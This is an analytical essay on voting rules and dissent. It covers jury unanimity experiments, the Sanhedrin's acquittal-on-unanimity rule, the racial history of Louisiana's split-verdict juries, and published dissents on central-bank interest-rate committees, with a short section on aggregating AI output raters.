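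A jar stood in for the defendant. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each participant privately drew one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted on which jar it was. Each draw pointed to the right jar 70% of the time, and both kinds of error had the same effect on payment, so the conditions matched the worked example above.

Many participants voted strategically. Under unanimity with no straw poll, those whose ball suggested innocence voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. The rate rose with group size, as predicted, but by less than the theory predicts.

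But the group verdicts contradicted Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, as unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority rule did. The two findings are compatible because a unanimous verdict is very sensitive to how each person votes. If doubters vote guilty 48% of the time instead of 65%, and everyone else always votes guilty, six people convict an innocent defendant about 7% of the time instead of 19%. People also make mistakes, and one mistaken vote for innocence prevents a conviction under unanimity, whereas a couple of mistaken votes for guilt can produce one under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the group verdicts with a model in which people err at random but make serious errors less often.

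The evidence therefore supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of jurors' incentives more than their conclusion about innocent defendants. A juror may well vote guilty against their own impression, but unanimity may still protect the innocent because one colleague who votes not guilty is enough to prevent a conviction.

Participants mostly reported their own clues truthfully in the straw polls. But a straw poll is a limited form of deliberation, because each juror can share only one word.

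Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv allowed fuller discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). They tested simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, each with three distributions of preferences, ranging from groups whose members all wanted the same thing to groups with conflicting interests. Some groups voted without communicating, while others could first send one another any messages they liked.

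In silent groups, the voting rules led to clearly different decisions, roughly as theories of strategic voting predict. Communication greatly reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule. Although participants could choose who received their messages, they generally wrote to the whole group and revealed their private information, even where conflicting interests gave some of them a reason to hide it. Their messages predicted the group's decision well.

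People were therefore more honest with each other than Coughlan's condition would suggest. This is encouraging for juries, but the laboratory groups had an easier task because each member held a separate clue of known quality, and combining the clues was obviously useful. Real jurors hear the same testimony and differ mainly in how they interpret it, so discussion gives them less new information to pool and more opportunity to persuade one another of the same mistake.

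### When unanimity looks suspicious

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, each additional guilty vote is further evidence of guilt, even if strategic voting weakens that evidence. Under ancient Jewish law, by contrast, a bench of 23 Sanhedrin judges tried ordinary capital cases, and the accused went free if all 23 voted to convict.

The Talmud's explanation is that the judges had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The medieval jurist Maimonides reasoned that a capital bench should include someone willing to argue for the accused. Two modern works explain the rule using probability and support it to different degrees.

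Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, begin with police line-ups. Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They then allow a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

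If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect initially has a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%. Further agreement lowers it, to 52% with thirteen witnesses. In a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses would be very unlikely to all identify even a guilty suspect, so a biased line-up becomes the more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues find that ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased.

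Some disagreement makes the case for guilt stronger. In the model with 1% bias, eight identifications from thirteen witnesses put the probability of guilt at 99.9%, because ordinary witnesses looking at the right person would agree about that often. A single dissenter helps much less. Twelve identifications out of thirteen give only 62%, because a biased line-up often produces that result too. The model therefore supports suspicion of any agreement higher than the judges' known accuracy can explain, whether or not it is unanimous.

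Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, makes a stronger case for the Sanhedrin's exact rule by assuming a different kind of failure. A king or prosecutor may have captured the bench, in which case all the judges vote to convict regardless of the evidence. Suppose this happens with probability $\lambda$, and that otherwise each of the $n$ judges votes independently and is right with probability $p$. If fewer than all the judges vote to convict, the bench must be free. The evidence from $k$ votes then multiplies the odds of guilt by

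$$L(k) = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2k-n}$$

If all $n$ vote to convict, the bench may be free or captured, and the multiplier is

$$L(n) = \frac{(1-\lambda)p^n+\lambda}{(1-\lambda)(1-p)^n+\lambda}$$

If 23 judges are each right 70% of the time and one bench in a thousand is captured, a unanimous guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.3, compared with 2.3 for a 12–11 vote and more than fifty million for a 22–1 vote. In Dewan's account, the lone dissent shows that the bench was not captured, because a captured bench would have been unanimous.

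The multiplier is that large because the calculation assumes captors never stage a dissent. If one bench in a hundred is captured, and one captured bench in a hundred stages a single dissenting vote, the multiplier for a 22–1 vote falls to about 28. Dewan proves that the rule remains optimal if staged dissent is rare enough, and argues that the Sanhedrin's procedure made it rare. Scribes wrote down each judge's reasons, later courts could rely on the minority's view, and the judges reconsidered the case overnight. A planted dissenter would have had to give an argument that could withstand scrutiny and keep the secret until morning. Without such requirements, a captor would only need to tell one judge to vote no.

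The rule also creates a strategic incentive opposite to the one Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe. The Sanhedrin's judges voted in order of seniority, starting with the most junior. If the first 22 have voted to convict, the last judge can secure a conviction only by voting to acquit. Dewan treats this as an advantage, because a free bench that wants to convict can always do so. But the recorded dissent may come from a judge who was convinced of the defendant's guilt, so it shows that the bench was free but is not reliable evidence of whether anyone disagreed.

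Dewan limits the argument to cases where a captor needs a guaranteed conviction of a particular person and one honest judge might prevent it, as in a show trial. It doesn't apply to a court that someone controls through a dependable majority. After Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal from 2015, the remaining independent judges kept dissenting publicly, but their dissents did not show that the court was free.

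### Raters who vote alone

People who rate AI outputs usually work separately and may never learn how developers will combine their answers. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument applies to voters who know the voting rule, care about the group's result and consider what they can infer from the other votes. A rater who doesn't know the rule can't work out when their vote would be decisive, so they don't have this reason to vote against their own judgment.

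The arithmetic at the start of this section is then a better guide than the equilibrium. Suppose a developer labels a reply harmful only if all six raters call it harmful, and each rater is independently right 70% of the time. The developer would wrongly label 0.07% of harmless replies and miss 88% of harmful ones. Real juries can reduce such misses by talking, and strategic jurors reduce them by voting guilty more readily, but raters who don't confer or adjust their votes in this way do not. Unless false alarms are far worse than misses, requiring fewer votes makes more sense.

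Raters may have other reasons to misreport. Those who could lose work by disagreeing with their employer, as InstructGPT's applicants could, have reason to give whatever answer the employer expects, regardless of the aggregation rule. The jury experiments did not test this incentive, which differs from a juror's.

Coughlan's defence of unanimity applies only partly to AI raters. A developer could treat a split among raters like a mistrial and send the item to a new group, but with the six raters above, 88% of items would need a new group after the first round. The developer also cannot assume that the choice of rule matters little, because Goeree and Yariv found that discussion removed most of the differences between rules, and raters who work alone do not discuss items.

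Suspicion of unanimity applies more directly to AI raters, because they can share errors without voting strategically. When Kohli's nine AI judges were unanimous, they were wrong far more often than unanimous independent judges would have been, but their unanimous answers were still more reliable than the panel's majority answers in general. A developer should therefore trust unanimous agreement less than the number of judges suggests, but these results give no reason to prefer a split vote.

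A lone dissent among raters is also weaker evidence than one on Dewan's bench. It may come from the only person who noticed a problem, or from someone who clicked the wrong button. The Sanhedrin's scribes wrote down reasons that other judges could examine, but a developer who sees only a click has no reasons to check.

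## Minority jurors under split verdicts and under unanimity

Theories of strategic voting treat jurors as interchangeable, so they predict how many jurors will dissent but not which ones. On real juries, dissenters may come disproportionately from one group, and the number of votes needed for a verdict can then determine whether that group has any influence. Louisiana is the best-documented example. From 1898 until a reform that voters approved in 2018, its juries could convict people of serious crimes even if up to three of the twelve jurors disagreed, a limit later lowered to two.

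### How two states came to allow split verdicts

Louisiana required unanimous jury verdicts for most of the nineteenth century. In 1898 a constitutional convention reduced the number of votes needed for a verdict from twelve to nine. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), one committee chairman said the convention's purpose was to "establish the supremacy of the white race". The delegates could not openly ban Black jurors, because the Court would have struck down the ban. The U.S. Senate had also just called for an investigation into whether Louisiana was excluding Black people from juries.

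A lower threshold achieved much the same result without mentioning race. According to 64 Parishes' *Non-Unanimous Juries*, about 16% of those eligible for jury service in New Orleans were Black. A representative jury would therefore have had two Black members, and the other ten could convict without them. As the historian Thomas Aiello described the delegates' reasoning to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the federal government would stay away if Black people could still serve, but "their votes won't actually matter".

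The evidence of motive for the jury rule itself is indirect. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the convention's records contain no explicit racial reason for it, and a state appeals court had rejected a challenge on that ground. In *The Jim Crow Jury*, the law professor Frampton (2018) looked for the reason in newspapers. Editors across the South had complained that a single Black juror could prevent a conviction, and some argued that white mobs would stop lynching people if juries convicted more readily. These arguments show what people at the time expected such a rule to do, though the editors were not the delegates. Neither state contested this history before the Supreme Court.

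Oregon adopted split verdicts in 1934, after one juror held out in the murder trial of Jacob Silverman. According to the Oregon Encyclopedia, the other eleven wanted to convict him of first-degree murder, but the jury compromised on manslaughter. ProPublica links the public anger that followed to Silverman being Jewish and the victim Protestant. Oregon's new rule required only ten of twelve votes but exempted first-degree murder, so it would not have allowed the eleven jurors to convict Silverman of that charge.

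In 1972 the Supreme Court upheld the split-verdict rules of Louisiana and Oregon, even though five of the nine justices thought that the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees trial by jury, requires unanimity. One of the five, Lewis Powell, was alone in thinking that this requirement did not fully bind the states. He therefore formed a majority with the four justices who thought that unanimity's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

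Louisiana's next constitutional convention, which began in 1973, raised the threshold to ten votes. Supporters of split verdicts said they saved jurors' time and avoided retrials. According to the Associated Press' *An Odd Louisiana Law Discriminates And Drives Incarceration*, the rule's origins did not come up in the debate. But race did come up. Frampton's brief for The Juror Project (2022), a group that educates people about jury service, quotes the convention's vice chairman arguing for a higher threshold because most of the people juries convicted were poor and from minorities.

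In 2018, 64% of Louisiana's voters approved an amendment requiring unanimity for crimes committed from 2019 onwards. Most of the state's district attorneys opposed it, but Frampton notes that their association stayed neutral, because it takes positions on important matters only when its members are unanimous. The Supreme Court settled the question nationally in 2020. A Louisiana jury had convicted Evangelisto Ramos by ten votes to two, and Ramos was serving life without parole. The Court ruled that no state may convict anyone of a serious offence without a unanimous jury. (Its opinion describes the 1898 rule as permitting 10–2 verdicts, but that threshold came later.)

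### The convictions that still stand

*Ramos* applied to cases still on appeal. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to older convictions but left states free to do so. Oregon's courts had to vacate more than 470 convictions because of *Ramos*, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Oregon Supreme Court Strikes Down Nonunanimous Jury Verdicts* (2023). In December 2022 the Oregon Supreme Court extended the ruling to cases whose appeals had ended. Prosecutors then offered most of the prisoners plea deals with shorter sentences.

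Louisiana's Supreme Court voted 5–2 against doing the same. As NCJA's *Louisiana Court Refuses to Budge on Non-Unanimous Verdicts* reports, Justice Scott Crichton wrote that the decision belonged to the legislature, or to the governor through clemency. Some prosecutors had been using plea deals to revisit old cases, but a 2024 law restricted that practice. In 2025, state senators rejected a bill that would have let prisoners ask for new trials.

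A more limited bill, introduced in 2026, would have created a temporary committee to consider these prisoners for parole. KATC reported that Democrats and advocacy groups thought it did not go far enough. The Senate returned it to the calendar on 20 April, the last action listed in the Louisiana Legislature's *SB215* (2026). Estimates of how many people remain in prison on split verdicts range from 900, in The Lens' *‘It’s just not fair’* (2025), to more than 1,000. CBS News' *How can you win?* reported in November 2026 that some are still in the state penitentiary at Angola.

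### Who the outvoted jurors were

*The Advocate*, a Louisiana newspaper, reviewed about 3,000 felony trials over six years. It found 993 convictions by twelve-member juries for which it could document the vote. One or two jurors had voted against the verdict in 40% of them. The share was 43% when the defendant was Black and 33% when the defendant was white.

Finding out how each juror had voted was harder. According to the Associated Press, Louisiana judges often did not poll the jury and usually sealed the results when they did. The clerk of court in East Baton Rouge, the state's most populous parish, helped the reporters find individual votes for about two-thirds of the parish's 200 convictions by such juries between 2011 and 2016. Elsewhere they used trial transcripts, court worksheets and the slips on which jurors had confirmed or rejected the verdict.

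Frampton used the newspaper's data to study 199 split guilty verdicts by racially mixed juries. Black jurors cast 31.3% of all votes but 51.2% of the votes to acquit, while white jurors cast 64.1% of all votes and 43.4% of the votes to acquit. A Black juror was therefore about two and a half times as likely as a white juror to vote to acquit. The newspaper's own analysis found a similar pattern both in East Baton Rouge, where the ratio was 2.7 across 46 split verdicts, and in other parts of the state, where it was 2.4 across 63.

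Despite these ratios, Frampton's percentages imply that most Black jurors on these juries voted to convict. Since a split conviction had one or two dissenters, the percentages imply that 14% to 27% of the Black jurors voted to acquit, compared with 6% to 11% of the white jurors.

The sample also leaves out unanimous verdicts, acquittals and hung juries. It is therefore good evidence of who was outvoted when a jury convicted without unanimity, but not of how often race divides juries in general. The reporters could use only trials whose records survived, and they said the 63 cases from outside East Baton Rouge were too few to represent their parishes.

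No one can tell from the votes alone which side was right. Innocence Project New Orleans (2020) looked at innocent people convicted by split juries and found that the outvoted jurors were three times more likely to be Black than white. But it included only cases where the dissenters turned out to be right, so it doesn't show how often dissenters are right.

Lawyers who know how many votes a verdict requires can also select a jury with that number in mind. At Calvin Collier's first trial for armed robbery in East Baton Rouge, the jury had three Black members and could not reach a verdict. At the second, prosecutors removed eight potential jurors without having to give a reason, and all eight were Black. Two Black jurors remained, and the jury convicted Collier 10–2. In 1989 the state's Supreme Court voted 4–3 to order a new trial.

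Collier's case was extreme, but small changes in a jury's composition could matter a lot. In Ascension Parish, about half of all juries would have had at least three Black members if officials had drawn jurors at random from the adult population. Fewer than one in five did. With two Black jurors instead of three, the others could convict without either of their votes. The same can happen to any small group on a larger panel, including a group of AI raters.

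The rule also affected charges. Juries of six tried lesser crimes and had to be unanimous. Dan Claitor, a state senator and former prosecutor, told a legislative hearing that he had often brought more serious charges because ten votes of twelve were easier to get than six of six. For example, if each juror independently favours conviction with probability 0.9, at least ten of twelve will do so 89% of the time, but all six only 53%.

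### Votes that nobody has to answer

The legal scholar Kim Taylor-Thompson called such dissents "empty votes" in 2000, partly because they cannot change the verdict. She also argued that if ten votes are enough, the majority can stop listening once it has them, and may leave even a dissenter's good doubts unanswered. Under unanimity, eleven jurors who want to convict must persuade the twelfth, give way or accept a hung jury.

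At the trial of Thedrick Edwards, in whose case the Supreme Court later refused to apply *Ramos* to old convictions, JonRe Taylor was the only Black juror and the only one to vote not guilty on all nine charges. The jury acquitted Edwards of one charge and convicted him of the other eight by votes of 10–2 or 11–1. Taylor later explained her doubts in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Jonre Taylor in Support of Petitioner* (2020). No DNA or fingerprint evidence linked Edwards to the crimes. The one victim who picked out his photograph had also confidently picked out someone who was not a suspect. Edwards had confessed on video, but only in a third interrogation, after two that the police did not record, and he withdrew the confession at trial. The other jurors may have had good answers to these doubts, but they could convict Edwards without giving them.

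Other jurors described the same experience. Robin Edgens, who is white and dissented in a murder trial, said of the deliberations, "We got to 10, and we're done." Melissa Dottley did not know that ten votes were enough and was surprised when deliberations ended without anyone trying to change her mind.

Frampton describes the 199 verdicts as proof of the empty-vote hypothesis. They are strong evidence that the rule disproportionately cancelled Black jurors' votes, but a count of votes cannot show whether the other jurors had listened to them. Split juries deliberated for a median of 121 minutes, compared with 77 for unanimous ones, probably because harder cases divide jurors and make even ten votes hard to reach. These times don't measure how long juries kept talking after they had ten votes.

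Mock juries allow a fairer comparison, because researchers can give the same case to juries under different rules. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), the psychologists Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial to 69 juries drawn from people called for jury service in Massachusetts. The juries needed twelve, ten or eight votes to reach a verdict. Those that needed fewer votes deliberated for less time, and jurors in small factions spoke less. Juries that had to be unanimous discussed the evidence more thoroughly. The results support the claim that lowering the threshold also changes how jurors deliberate, although no defendant's freedom was at stake.

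### What unanimity cost

Before the 2018 vote, some district attorneys warned that requiring unanimity would produce many more hung juries. A later newspaper analysis found no such increase. Between 2011 and 2016, 4.6% of nearly 2,000 trials before twelve-member juries ended in a hung jury, according to the National Criminal Justice Association. After the change, juries in seven of the state's busiest districts failed to agree on at least one charge in 24 of 542 trials, or 4.4%. These samples are big enough to rule out a large increase, but not one of one or two percentage points.

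This is surprising because 40% of convictions in the earlier survey had at least one dissenter. Most juries that would once have split must now be reaching agreement, or their cases are not reaching trial. Lawyers told the newspaper that deliberations had become longer, that they chose jurors more cautiously, and that plea discussions were sometimes fuller. They also thought juries might be compromising more often by convicting on a lesser charge.

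Some dissenters presumably persuade the majority, while others give in. Edgens said she might have voted guilty if the jury had talked longer or needed her vote. Lorenzo Neff, who dissented in a manslaughter trial, said he would have held out. The proportion of jurors like Edgens to jurors like Neff can't be worked out from the rate of hung juries, so that rate is weak evidence of how much influence dissenters gained.

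### The case for outvoting a holdout

Hung juries are rare on average, but when a verdict must be unanimous, one juror can still prevent one after a long trial. In 2026 a Massachusetts jury considered whether Lindsay Clancy, who had killed her three children, was criminally responsible. The prosecution had to prove that she was sane. After 21 days of testimony and 40 hours of deliberation, eleven jurors voted not guilty and one voted guilty, so the judge declared a mistrial. The foreperson said in a television interview that the lone juror had admitted to having reasonable doubt but still refused to acquit, according to WBRZ's *Holdout juror in Lindsay Clancy trial said he had reasonable doubt* (2026).

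Under a ten-vote rule, Clancy would have been acquitted. Snowden (2026), the founder of The Juror Project, nevertheless defends the result in *The unpopular vote*, arguing that reasonable doubt is subjective and that holdouts force juries to examine the evidence instead of rushing to a verdict. The first point is fair, but it does little to justify the result if the foreperson's account is accurate, because this juror had the doubt that the law treats as sufficient to acquit. Snowden also calls unanimity a safeguard against the government taking away someone's liberty, which is a good reason to let one juror block a conviction but not an acquittal.

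A rule can require more votes for one verdict than for the other. Scottish juries have fifteen members and do not hang, because the accused is acquitted if too few vote guilty. Until the end of 2025, eight votes were enough to convict. Since 1 January 2026, a conviction has required at least two-thirds of the jury, or ten votes, according to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*. Six jurors can now prevent a conviction, whereas it used to take eight.

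The Scottish Parliament passed the change by 71 votes to 46, together with the abolition of "not proven", a second form of acquittal. The Law Society of Scotland's *New laws send criminal justice system into uncharted waters* (2025) called the reforms untested. In June 2026, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) said it was too early to assess their effects. The new threshold makes convictions harder without allowing deadlocks, but five jurors can still be outvoted, and the majority does not have to answer them, just as ten jurors in Louisiana did not have to answer two.

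### Power without a record

Juries deliberate in secret and give no reasons for their verdicts. Secrecy protects jurors from retaliation and lets them speak freely, but it also makes it hard to find out what a dissenter thought.

In 1980 a New Orleans jury convicted 19-year-old Lloyd Gray of rape by ten votes to two, and he received a life sentence. Court records did not show who the dissenters were. ProPublica reports that Gray's lawyers learned only in 2024 that both were Black. The discovery mattered because a justice of Louisiana's Supreme Court had argued in 2022 that prisoners should get new trials if they could prove that a Black juror had voted to acquit. One of the dissenters, Elizabeth Sensley, told an investigator for Gray's lawyers, "I knew that my voice would not matter." Taylor's reasons likewise became public only because she submitted a brief thirteen years after the trial.

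Unanimity gives jurors like Sensley and Taylor the power to prevent a conviction, but no way to put their reasons on record. A holdout who wins a compromise may leave no public trace except a conviction on a lesser charge. If the holdout gives in, the verdict looks the same as one that all twelve jurors believed from the start. Even in Clancy's case, the public knows about the lone juror's reasoning only from another juror.

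Researchers could learn more if courts let them study deliberations, and the Scottish reforms include measures to allow more detailed research of this kind. In Louisiana, since the change that gave minority jurors a veto, new convictions no longer produce the kind of evidence that Frampton used. Every juror has to vote guilty, so researchers can't tell from the votes who had doubts.

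## Published votes and dissents on interest-rate committees

Unlike jurors, members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee now put their reasons on the public record along with their votes.

### From proposition to publication

The first meeting for which the Bank of England published each member's reasons ended on 5 November 2025. According to the Bank's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), members began by discussing how securely inflation was falling and how much slack, or unused capacity, the economy had. Andrew Bailey, the Governor, then asked them to vote on a single proposition, to keep Bank Rate, the benchmark rate, at 4%. Bailey, Megan Greene, Clare Lombardelli, Catherine Mann and Huw Pill voted in favour. Sarah Breeden, Swati Dhingra, Dave Ramsden and Alan Taylor voted against, preferring 3.75%. The next day the Bank published the members' names and preferred rates,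 with a signed paragraph from each of the nine.

These paragraphs show that members who voted the same way had different reasons. Four of the five who voted to hold worried mainly that inflation would persist. Bailey, the fifth, found the arguments for persistent inflation less convincing than those for weak demand and expected further cuts, but wanted to see whether one month of good data would last. His view of the economy was arguably closer to the minority's. The minority also differed. Dhingra thought the rate should already have been lower, and Taylor rejected the central forecast as too strong, while Ramsden gave that forecast weight and Breeden wanted only gradual cuts.

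Members often cited the same staff research to support opposite conclusions. Lombardelli and Mann cited an analysis of household inflation expectations when warning that high expectations could push up wages and prices. Bailey, Dhingra, Ramsden and Taylor also cited it but expected the effect to be limited. Once the wage data arrive, anyone can ask the members who were wrong what they missed.

The Bank made the change as part of its response to a 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. It had asked him to examine its forecasting after inflation rose far above its predictions, and he recommended putting less emphasis on a single central forecast and publishing alternative scenarios. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented the signed paragraphs and the new scenarios as one package. The scenarios described one future in which inflation persisted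 and another in which demand weakened. Members' votes depended partly on which they found more likely, and signed paragraphs could show those differences more clearly than a collective summary could.

### What averaging would have done

The nine preferred rates in November 2025 had a mean of

$$\frac{5 \times 4 + 4 \times 3.75}{9} = \frac{35}{9} \approx 3.89\%$$

Nobody voted for the average, 3.89%. The median, the middle value when all nine votes are put in order, was 4%, the rate the committee chose.

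Majority voting tends to select the median of the members' preferred rates, for a reason the economist Duncan Black set out in 1948. Suppose each member likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. In a vote between the median and any lower rate, the middle member and everyone who prefers a rate above the median will choose the median, and together they are a majority. The median beats any higher rate for the same reason.

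In August 2025 the committee needed two votes to reach a decision. Four members wanted to keep the rate at 4.25%, four wanted 4%, and Taylor wanted 3.75%, so no option had a majority. On the second vote Taylor supported 4%, the median position, and it passed 5–4.

Averaging would also encourage members to exaggerate. If Taylor had asked for 3% in November instead of 3.75%, the mean would have fallen to 3.81%, and a colleague who wanted a higher rate could have raised it again by asking for 5%. The median would have stayed the same in both cases.

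There is still a case for 3.89%. If the harm from a wrong rate grows with the square of the error, and each member's preference is an honest guess at the best rate, it makes sense to choose the rate with the smallest total squared distance from the nine guesses. That total is 0.14 at 3.89% and 0.25 at 4%. But the members' preferences differed partly because they saw the economy differently. Greene doubted that policy was meaningfully restrictive, whereas Dhingra and Taylor thought it far too restrictive. And nobody would have been answerable for a rate of 3.89%, since none of the nine members argued for it in their paragraphs.

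The mean is easier to defend when people are forecasting a quantity, such as next year's inflation. For forecasts $f_1, \dots, f_n$ with mean $\bar f$, and an outcome $y$,

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. If three people forecast inflation of 2%, 2.5% and 3.6% and it turns out to be 3%, their average squared error is 0.54, but the squared error of their mean, 2.7%, is only 0.09, even though none of them forecast 2.7%. Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, and it requires them to report what they actually expect.

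### Does a published minority foreshadow the next decision?

In September 2026 the committee voted six to three to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, with the minority preferring 4%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England maintains benchmark interest rate at 3.75 pct* (2026). Four of the six who voted to hold had indicated that the case for a rise was getting stronger, according to ActionForex's *BoE Held Rates on 6-3 Vote, but Four More Policymakers are Moving* (2026). At its next meeting, in November, the committee raised the rate to 4%. The vote on a quarter-point rise had moved from 3–6 to 8–1 in favour, according to Popowicz's *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (2026). Mann, the one dissenter, voted for a bigger rise, so no member voted to hold.

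September's count alone put a rise two votes short of a majority. Adding the four members who were moving towards a rise gives seven out of nine, which is much closer to what happened.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025) reports a 5–4 vote to cut the rate to 3.75%, as the minority had wanted in November. Bailey joined them in December, which is unsurprising given the paragraph he had signed earlier.

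But a minority's votes can also wrongly predict the next change in rates. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, February 2026* (2026) reports that five members voted to hold the rate at 3.75% and four voted to cut it to 3.5%. September's decision was the sixth hold in a row, according to Investment Week's *Bank of England bucks trend of global interest rate hikes to hold* (2026), and by then higher energy costs had changed the outlook for inflation. The next change was a rise in November.

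The table compares the mean preferred rate with the chosen rate at seven meetings. For August 2025, it uses first preferences. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* gives the final votes for the three earliest meetings.

| Meeting | Rate chosen | Members' preferred rates | Mean | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4% | one 3.75%, four 4%, four 4.25% | 4.08% | Cut |
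| September 2025 | 4% | two 3.75%, seven 4% | 3.94% | Cut |
| November 2025 | 4% | four 3.75%, five 4% | 3.89% | Cut |
| December 2025 | 3.75% | five 3.75%, four 4% | 3.86% | Rise |
| February 2026 | 3.75% | four 3.5%, five 3.75% | 3.64% | Rise |
| September 2026 | 3.75% | six 3.75%, three 4% | 3.83% | Rise |
| November 2026 | 4% | eight 4%, one 4.25% | 4.03% | Not yet known |

The mean pointed in the direction of the next rate change at four of the six meetings for which that change is known. One of the four, December 2025, looks partly like luck, because the minority wanted to wait before cutting and the rise came eleven months later, after a jump in energy costs. The mean pointed the wrong way in August 2025 for a related reason, since members who oppose a cut do not necessarily want the next change to be a rise.

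Six meetings are too few to settle the question, but economists have tested it on longer records. Petra Gerlach-Kristen used the same measure, the gap between the average preferred rate and the chosen one, in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004). The gap helped predict later rate changes, even after she accounted for financial market expectations. Roman Horváth, Kateřina Šmídková and Jan Zápal found in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (2012) that voting records were informative in all five countries they studied: the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

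Horváth and his co-authors also modelled when votes should help forecast the committee's behaviour. Members must be uncertain about the best rate, and they must vote with enough independence from one another and the chair. If everyone follows the chair, the votes add no information beyond the decision itself. Condorcet's theorem requires the same independence.

None of this shows that dissenters persuade their colleagues. They may simply react sooner to data that their colleagues respond to later. The distinction hardly matters for predicting interest rates, but it matters when judging whether a dissent had any influence.

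### Named dissents in the United States

The Federal Reserve names dissenters and their preferred action straight after a meeting, but publishes the minutes summarising their reasons three weeks later. Dissenters can explain themselves sooner, as Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, did two days after the July 2026 meeting in *Statement from Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland president Beth Hammack* (2026). The Bank of England, by contrast, now publishes every member's reasons at once, including those of the majority.

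On 29 April 2026 the American committee voted 8–4 to keep its target range at 3.5 to 3.75%. That was the most dissents at one meeting in 34 years, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). Only one of the four dissenters wanted a different interest rate, which the vote count alone does not show. According to the Federal Reserve's statement (2026), Stephen Miran preferred a quarter-point cut. Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan supported the rate but objected to an "easing bias" in the statement, wording that suggested the next move would probably be a cut.

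Eleven of the twelve members agreed on the rate. Of the four dissenters, only Miran wanted it lower, and the other three wanted the Fed to stop hinting at cuts.

Averaging the preferred rates would have been even more misleading than the count. If each range is represented by its midpoint, eleven members wanted 3.625% and Miran wanted 3.375%, which gives a mean of 3.604%. That mean would have shown only a slight pull towards a cut. It would not have reflected the disagreement of Hammack, Kashkari and Logan, because they preferred the rate the committee chose.

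The dissents at the Federal Reserve's July 2026 meeting turned out to be a better guide to policy than the majority's vote. In June all twelve members had voted to hold rates, as investingLive's *The full statement from the June 2026 Fed rate decision* (2026) shows. In July the committee voted 9–3 to hold again, with Hammack, Kashkari and Logan voting for a quarter-point rise, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In September the committee raised rates by a quarter point.

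Miran's dissent was also less informative because people expected it. Burns reported for Reuters that it was Miran's sixth in a row, whereas the other three dissents were a surprise. A member who always votes the same way reveals little about how conditions have changed. Readers need the dissenters' names, not just the number of dissents, to notice this.

However, the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that investors already put high odds on a quarter-point rise before the September meeting, partly because of inflation data and partly because of Fed officials' statements. The sequence from April to September fits the view that dissents foreshadow decisions, but it can't show how much July's three votes added to what investors learned from other sources.

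The statement carried by Morningstar shows that when the committee held the new range in October, Hammack was the only one of July's three dissenters to vote against the decision again. The other dissenter was Lisa Cook, who had never dissented before and whom the White House was trying to remove. *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* (Irwin, 2026) adds that the governors in Washington had mostly followed the chair in recent decades, though this norm has broken down since 2024.

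Some press accounts of these votes need checking against the Fed's statements. In April, Miran, a governor, and three Reserve Bank presidents all dissented. Yet *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) described October's dissents by a governor and a president as the first such combination in 34 years. That could be right only if dissenting "together" means wanting the same thing, which readers can check only from the members' stated preferences.

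The Fed's April statement named everyone who voted for or against the decision, but its July and October statements gave only the vote total and the dissenters' names. Readers can still work out who was in the majority if they know which committee members voted.

### Votes without names, and no votes at all

The Reserve Bank of Australia publishes the vote count but not how each member voted. It began doing this in July 2025, when its Monetary Policy Board kept the rate at 3.85% by six votes to three. Two years earlier, an independent review had recommended publishing unattributed votes to disclose disagreement while protecting board members from personal pressure.

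This is roughly what an English jury's foreman discloses after a majority conviction, and it has similar limits. Nobody outside the board can tell whether the same three people lose every time or a different three at each meeting. The difference matters for forecasting and for judging whether outvoting them is fair. If the Bank of England had used this system in November 2025, the public would have known that the vote was 5–4 but not that the Governor was the member closest to changing sides.

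The Australian bank's minutes describe the arguments for each option. This helps readers avoid the worst misreading of a bare vote count, such as assuming that all four dissenters in the Fed's April vote objected to the rate. But no particular member has to defend an argument that later proves wrong.

The European Central Bank publishes no record of votes. Its Governing Council consists of the bank's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' national central banks. The bank releases an account of each monetary policy discussion, in which phrases such as "some members" indicate how widely a view was held. Its president sometimes tells reporters whether a decision was unanimous.

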